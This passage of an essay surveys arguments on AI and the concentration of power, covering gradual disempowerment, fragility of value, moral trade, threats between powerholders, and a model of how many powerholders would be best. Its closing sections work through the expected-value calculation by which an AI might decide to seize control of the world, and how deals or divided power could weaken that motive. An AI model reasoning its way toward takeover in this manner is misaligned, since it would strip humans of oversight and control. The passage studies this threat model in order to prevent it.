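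The gap between the best closed models and open models helps protect against small groups. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download a model able to exploit them. Four months may be plenty for a large software company but far too little for a hospital with old equipment. Developers cannot take back an open model once they have released it. Widening the gap would give defenders more time, but it would also leave everyone else less able to resist whoever controls the leading systems.

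### Whether anyone would be in control

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control of the future without any person or machine seizing it, a possibility missed by arguments about rulers, which assume that somebody decides what happens. A company that kept humans in charge of its decisions would lose business to companies that handed them to faster and cheaper AI. A government that kept human soldiers and administrators would fear falling behind other governments. Companies that grew rich from automation would use their money to win laws and public attitudes that favoured more of it. Each might regret the overall result, but any that held back would be replaced by others that did not.

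In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but decide very little, and most economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In the worse one, machines outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford to live. The researchers say that making each AI do what its designers want would not prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

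If they are right, the kindness of powerful people matters less than it seems. cousin_it similarly expects competition between rulers to favour those who spend least on everyone else. Herd, who thinks that even a small share of a much larger economy would be plenty for everyone, replies that the contest would probably be brief. Generosity would hardly weaken a ruler in a short contest, but it could be fatal in a long one. Suppose two rivals can each double their resources every year, and one of them gives away 1% of what it has at the end of each year. After ten years, the generous one still has 90% as much as its rival, but after a century it has 37%.

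Competition has not decided everything in the past. Governments have banned child labour and limited working hours even though this raised costs for their own industries, and evidence from leaders' chance deaths suggests that individual autocrats make a difference. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those governments still needed their citizens. It is also unclear why company owners would lose control if their AI systems did what they wanted. They might become the few people whose wishes still counted. If one of them gained overwhelming power, the competition would end, and his character would matter a great deal again.

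## How the number of people in control affects the outcome

Most people would feel safer if many people shaped the future than if one person did, even if they expected to have no say themselves. Carlsmith noticed how common this intuition is, but he couldn't find a good argument for it that still works if value is fragile, so he asked for one.

### Why many slightly wrong rulers should be better than one

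Paul values understanding and achievement as well as pleasure, but he has no power. If Ines, who values only pleasure, rules alone and fills the universe with mindless bliss, Paul gets almost nothing he wants. Suppose instead that a thousand rulers divide the universe, each with values slightly different from Paul's. One makes bliss, another makes minds that know everything and feel nothing, and a third makes endless copies of one excellent life. If each part is nearly worthless to Paul, the whole is too, and dividing power has not helped him. In Carlsmith's similar example, dividing the universe between a paperclip maximiser and machines that make staples and thumb-tacks is no better than leaving it all to the paperclip maximiser.

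The rulers might also merge their aims instead of dividing up space. Yudkowsky has suggested that a group of sufficiently intelligent agents could probably behave as a single agent, since they would all gain by agreeing on one combined goal. But that goal would also differ slightly from Paul's. Carlsmith points out that both scenarios are predictions about what powerful agents would do and need evidence of their own.

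One answer he considers is that with more rulers, one of them is more likely to share Paul's values. But this changes the question, which was about a future where nobody with Paul's values has any power. If small differences in values are enough to ruin the future, a ruler's values would also have to match Paul's exactly, which is unlikely even among a thousand rulers.

Perhaps rivals stop each other from optimising to an extreme. A ruler with rivals might have to settle for 90% of what he could have had, and maybe only the pursuit of the last few per cent ruins the future for everyone else. Carlsmith could not think of a convincing example of this. Someone who controls one galaxy instead of a thousand can still arrange every atom of it to suit himself.

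Or perhaps something good comes from agents having to deal with each other, as in an ecosystem or a lively city. Carlsmith thinks this idea deserves more work, but he doesn't see why the result should be better for someone who takes no part in it.

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested a reason in reply to Carlsmith. When many people have power, each of them wants the others to be considerate, so they reward considerate behaviour and punish the opposite. Much of what people value is this kind of consideration, so this pressure moves the future towards things Paul would like. Several minds are also less likely than one to overlook something important. Cotton-Barratt added that the intuition may be evidence that value is only "kind of fragile", in which case more chances to get it right would help a lot.

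This is the best of the answers, but it depends on people continuing to need each other's goodwill. Rulers who had settled in separate, easily defended galaxies might stop caring what the others thought of them.

Matthew Barnett, who had earlier challenged MIRI over language models, replied with the example of a completely selfish man. Other people are together billions of times more powerful than he is and have quite different values, but they usually let him keep his home and savings because of laws, moral norms and ordinary respect, so he does fairly well by his own standards. This doesn't strictly solve the puzzle either, because the selfish man keeps a small share of the world, while Paul has none. But it suggests that someone with modest wants may need only a tiny share.

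Competition might also produce values that people would recognise. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) argues that human values are not an arbitrary list, because they evolved through the same harsh competition that produced all complex life. But competition also produced plankton, which presumably don't value anything. In a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith asked whether agents with good values might be at an inherent disadvantage against agents that care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as they can.

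### Moral trade

Trade is a clearer reason to prefer many rulers, at least for people who have something to offer. In a moral trade, parties with different values each give up what they care about less.

Suppose there are 100 galaxies, including our own, and two groups, the homebodies and the expansionists, each control half of every galaxy. The homebodies mainly want the Milky Way to be a pleasant place for people. Out of 100 points, they give 95 to the Milky Way and 5 to all the other galaxies together. The expansionists want as many flourishing beings as possible, wherever they are, and give each galaxy one point. Without trade, both groups score 50. If they trade so that the homebodies get the whole Milky Way and the expansionists get everything else, the scores rise to 95 and 99.

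A small minority can gain even more. If the expansionists start with only 1% of each galaxy, their part of the Milky Way is worth 0.95 points to the homebodies, who could trade as much as 19% of the distant galaxies for it. The expansionists' score could then rise from 1 to almost 20. If the homebodies cared fifty times less about distant galaxies, they would gladly trade all of them, and the expansionists, who began with 1% of everything, would end up with 99 out of 100 galaxies.

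Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a bargain of this kind, in which most people build a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and a few total utilitarians settle the other galaxies. People could also trade because some are more patient than others, or more willing to accept the risk that aliens already occupy a distant galaxy. Sometimes they could share the same resources. For example, a group that wants bliss and a group that wants wisdom might create beings who are both blissful and wise.

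Trade works less well between people who want nearly the same thing. Two religious groups who both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, have little to offer each other, and either might gain more from trading with an environmentalist. The fragility thesis is about small differences in values, so trade helps less in the cases that thesis describes.

### When trade is enough, and how threats could spoil it

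Trade can produce a mostly-great future only if some people reach the correct moral view and spend most of their resources on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind at least one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today. Those people need resources to trade, so if a handful of rulers hold power, there may be nobody with both the correct view and the resources.

The bargains must also be enforceable, and superintelligent AI might make enforcement much easier. Other groups must not forbid what the minority wants to buy. Most rich countries ban psychedelic drugs that a minority values highly and most people don't, and a majority could similarly ban the best uses of a galaxy. It also matters that people bargain early, because before they are rich they may be content with good things close to home, and they would be much harder to satisfy later.

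Even if all this goes well, somebody might use threats instead of offers. A person who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless an animal lover hands over some galaxies. If she hands over the galaxies, they will be used for something she considers worthless, and if she refuses, the animals may suffer. Either way, she would probably think the world worse than if the other person had never existed.

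Suppose 1% of all resources go to carrying out such threats and the rest to good things. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future's value falls from 1 to 0.98. If bad things count a hundred times as much, it falls to −0.01, which is worse than extinction. The table shows MacAskill and Moorhouse's judgement of how likely trade is to produce a mostly-great future under each moral view.

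| The correct moral view | If people carry out some threats | If they carry out none |
|---|---|---|
| Value has an upper limit, applied to good and bad together, and bad things don't count much more than good | Likely | Likely |
| The same, but bad things count much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has an upper limit, applied to good and bad separately | Unlikely, and perhaps worse than extinction | Likely |
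| Value has no upper limit | Uncertain at best | Doubtful, unless other groups' wants are unusually compatible |

Trade could therefore do a lot for moral views that a modest share of the universe can satisfy, but much less for views on which a larger share is always better.

Dividing power could make the future worse in one respect, because a sole ruler has nobody to threaten him. Courts already punish blackmail, but MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that no legal system so far rules out every threat that destroys value, which suggests that such threats are hard to distinguish from legitimate conduct. For example, someone might build a huge factory farm only to be paid to close it, and a court could struggle to prove that motive. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied threats in depth, and little public research exists, partly because writing about threats could make them more common.

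### Things that everyone wants a little

When two people both want as many galaxies as possible, trade can at most double what each gets, even if they find a way to use their galaxies that suits both almost perfectly. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a bargain that could achieve far more among many people.

Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each would most like to fill it with simulations of himself, which nobody else values. All of them also value flourishing civilisations, but only a thousandth as much per galaxy. If each person acts alone, he fills his galaxy with simulations of himself and gets 1,000 units of value. If they all agree to create civilisations instead, each gets one unit from every galaxy, or a million units in total. A single ruler with the same preferences would fill all million galaxies with simulations of himself. A group of fewer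 than a thousand owners would also choose simulations of themselves, because each would get less value from the agreement.

This bargain could also help someone with no power. Paul, who owns no galaxy, would much prefer the civilisations to the copies. If people's private wishes differ but they share wishes for things that he values too, a world with many rulers is better for him than a world with one, even though none of them has his exact values.

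But each owner would do best if everyone else built civilisations while he kept copying himself. Governments have usually solved such problems with taxes, so Forethought favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax, rather than giving people complete control of their own galaxies.

People may also share bad wishes, such as to punish wrongdoers excessively. Or the bargaining may stop too early, before it includes everyone. Suppose a billion people care a hundred times more about their nation's glory than about what all ten billion people on Earth value. They would rather bargain only with each other, because a bargain with the whole world would include only ten times as many people.

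The result also depends on how people divide their resources between themselves and good causes. Many people seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good the money does. If they keep doing this, the number of people in power makes no difference. If instead each person wants only a certain amount for themselves, one ruler may spend more on the common good than a million would, because only one person's wants have to be met first.

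### How many people should share power

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) tries to estimate how many powerholders would give the best chance of a near-best future. It uses a simple model, which it credits to MacAskill, with three kinds of people.

- **Easygoers** want a good life in and around the Milky Way and care little about distant galaxies.
- **Bodhisattvas**, named after the compassionate figures of Buddhism, have the correct values and want to fill as much of the universe as they can with diverse, flourishing beings.
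- **Rivals** also want as much of the universe as they can get, but for something incompatible, such as untouched wilderness or copies of themselves.

After AI has transformed the economy, an auction divides up space. The easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies and leave the distant ones cheap, so the bodhisattvas and rivals split the distant ones. With $B$ bodhisattvas and $R$ rivals, all equally rich, the future contains a fraction $B/(B+R)$ of the possible value. If there are no bodhisattvas, it contains almost none.

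Suppose each of $N$ powerholders is a bodhisattva with probability $p$ and a rival with probability $q$. The expected value is then

$$\frac{p}{p+q}\left(1-(1-p-q)^N\right)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one person wants the distant galaxies, and the fraction in front is the share that bodhisattvas can expect if somebody does. Forethought also considers a fourth type, destroyers, any one of whom would reduce the value of everything to zero. The table assumes that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. The last column also includes destroyers, who are one in a million.

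| Powerholders | Expected value, no destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 million | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 10 million | 0.50 | 0.00 |

A larger group does better in the model only because its members can trade. One bodhisattva can get the galaxies that thousands of easygoers don't want and give little in return. If every powerholder instead kept an equal share of the galaxies, the expected value without destroyers would be 0.0001 regardless of the group's size, because a larger group would be more likely to include a bodhisattva but would give that person a smaller share.

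The outcome therefore depends heavily on how rare rivals are. If one person in ten is a rival and one in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, the expected value never rises above about 0.001, and a few dozen powerholders are enough to come close to that limit. Forethought concedes that rivals could become this common, since people may come to want much more of the universe than they do now. In that case, it relies on bargains over shared wishes instead.

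The ideal number of powerholders depends mainly on how rare bodhisattvas and rivals are. With destroyers at one in a million, the ideal number in the example is about 27,000. If bodhisattvas and rivals were each one in ten, it would be about 55, and if they were each one in a million, it would be about 550,000. The frequency of destroyers matters less, since changing it from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million only raises the ideal number from about 5,500 to about 50,000.

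Nobody knows how rare bodhisattvas are. Forethought guesses that between 0.1% and 50% of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10% to 50% of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1% to 100% of those start with the right moral intuitions. Multiplying these guesses gives a range from one person in a million to one in four. Averaging over that range and assuming that rivals are about as common as bodhisattvas, Forethought finds that each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds about the same amount of value until there are between 100,000 and a million of them. Including destroyers lowers the best number of powerholders to about 10,000.

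Other considerations give similar figures. Forethought expects little further gain from bargains over shared wishes beyond a million people. It also thinks powerholders would reflect better if they had equals to argue with, but that ten to a hundred people would provide most of this benefit. Enlarging the group, up to about 10,000 people, makes it more likely to include someone who will have an AI search every known moral view for insights the others have missed. Overall, Forethought settles on 10,000 to a million powerholders.

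At the top of this range, adding more people no longer helps but does no harm, because without destroyers the value levels off rather than falling. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could ruin everything, since the others would probably see the danger and demand guarantees before letting anyone leave for other star systems. People who worry more about destructive uses of AI that many people control would put more weight on the lower figure.

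The estimate also assumes that powerholders differ from each other as much as randomly chosen people do. A group that seized power together would probably be much more alike, so a hundred conspirators might provide little more diversity than one. Another assumption is that, on the correct moral view, more resources are always better. The model also leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the likelihood that people who grab it are worse than average. For these reasons, Forethought guesses that the best number is above its estimated range. It concludes that a coup by a small group would be much worse than a gradual concentration of wealth that still left many people with power.

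### Fragility as a reason to seize power

All these bargains require people to accept a share of the future instead of fighting for the whole. That is harder if value is fragile, because each side may think the other's victory would leave it with nothing.

Carlsmith considers how fragility affects an AI's decision about whether to take over the world. If a takeover would be easy and certain to succeed, fragility hardly matters, because even a tiny gain would justify it. Fragility makes a bigger difference when the attempt could fail. Suppose the AI gives its own ideal future 100 points and a failed takeover zero. If it gives the human future 1 point, a takeover is worth attempting when the chance of success is above 1%. If it gives the human future 90 points, the chance must be above 90%.

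Humans can make the same calculation about a future run by AI, and two groups of humans can make it about each other. Each side then has a reason to strike first. Carlsmith finds it a little strange to imagine machines acting on such a philosophical idea, but thinks a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice if value is fragile.

Dividing power can weaken an AI's motive to seize it. If an AI needed the help of nine others with different values, it might expect only a tenth of the gains. It might also have moral qualms about the methods it would have to use. In *Joe Carlsmith*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Carlsmith said that when power is more distributed, the AI has to consider how much it would gain, how likely it is to succeed and how good its alternative is.

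MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most people who accept fragility should not try to gather as much power as possible. Suppose that nobody's values converge, and that you hold a billionth of the world's power. Spending your life increasing it a hundredfold might raise the value of the future by only a millionth of what it would be if you had complete control. But if values do converge widely, the future is already worth a good deal, and they think you could add more than that millionth by making extinction slightly less likely or the surviving future slightly better. Since you don't know which is true, they conclude that you should act mostly as though values converge. In a footnote, they admit that the argument fails for people who are already extremely powerful, who are the people it would be most useful to persuade.

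Carlsmith suggests making the alternative to seizing power more attractive. A little niceness towards the losing side would help, but it may not be enough, since a person can wish ants well and never do anything for them. He also suggests institutions and commitments that guarantee each side an acceptable share. These guarantees would help whether or not value is fragile, because people may dread being shut out of the future in either case.

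How much a deal with an AI helps depends on what the AI wants. Suppose humans promise it a tenth of all resources, and having everything would be worth 100 points to it. If its wants are easily satisfied, the tenth might be worth 90 points, and a takeover would be worth attempting only if success were almost certain. If it wants resources without limit, the tenth is worth 10 points, and it would still attempt a takeover with a 15% chance of success.

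The promise must also be credible. Once one side has overwhelming power, only its own character would make it keep its word, unless the parties had already built safeguards it could not remove. They would have to build these while each was still strong enough to insist on them. Carlsmith does not try to work out how they could do this.
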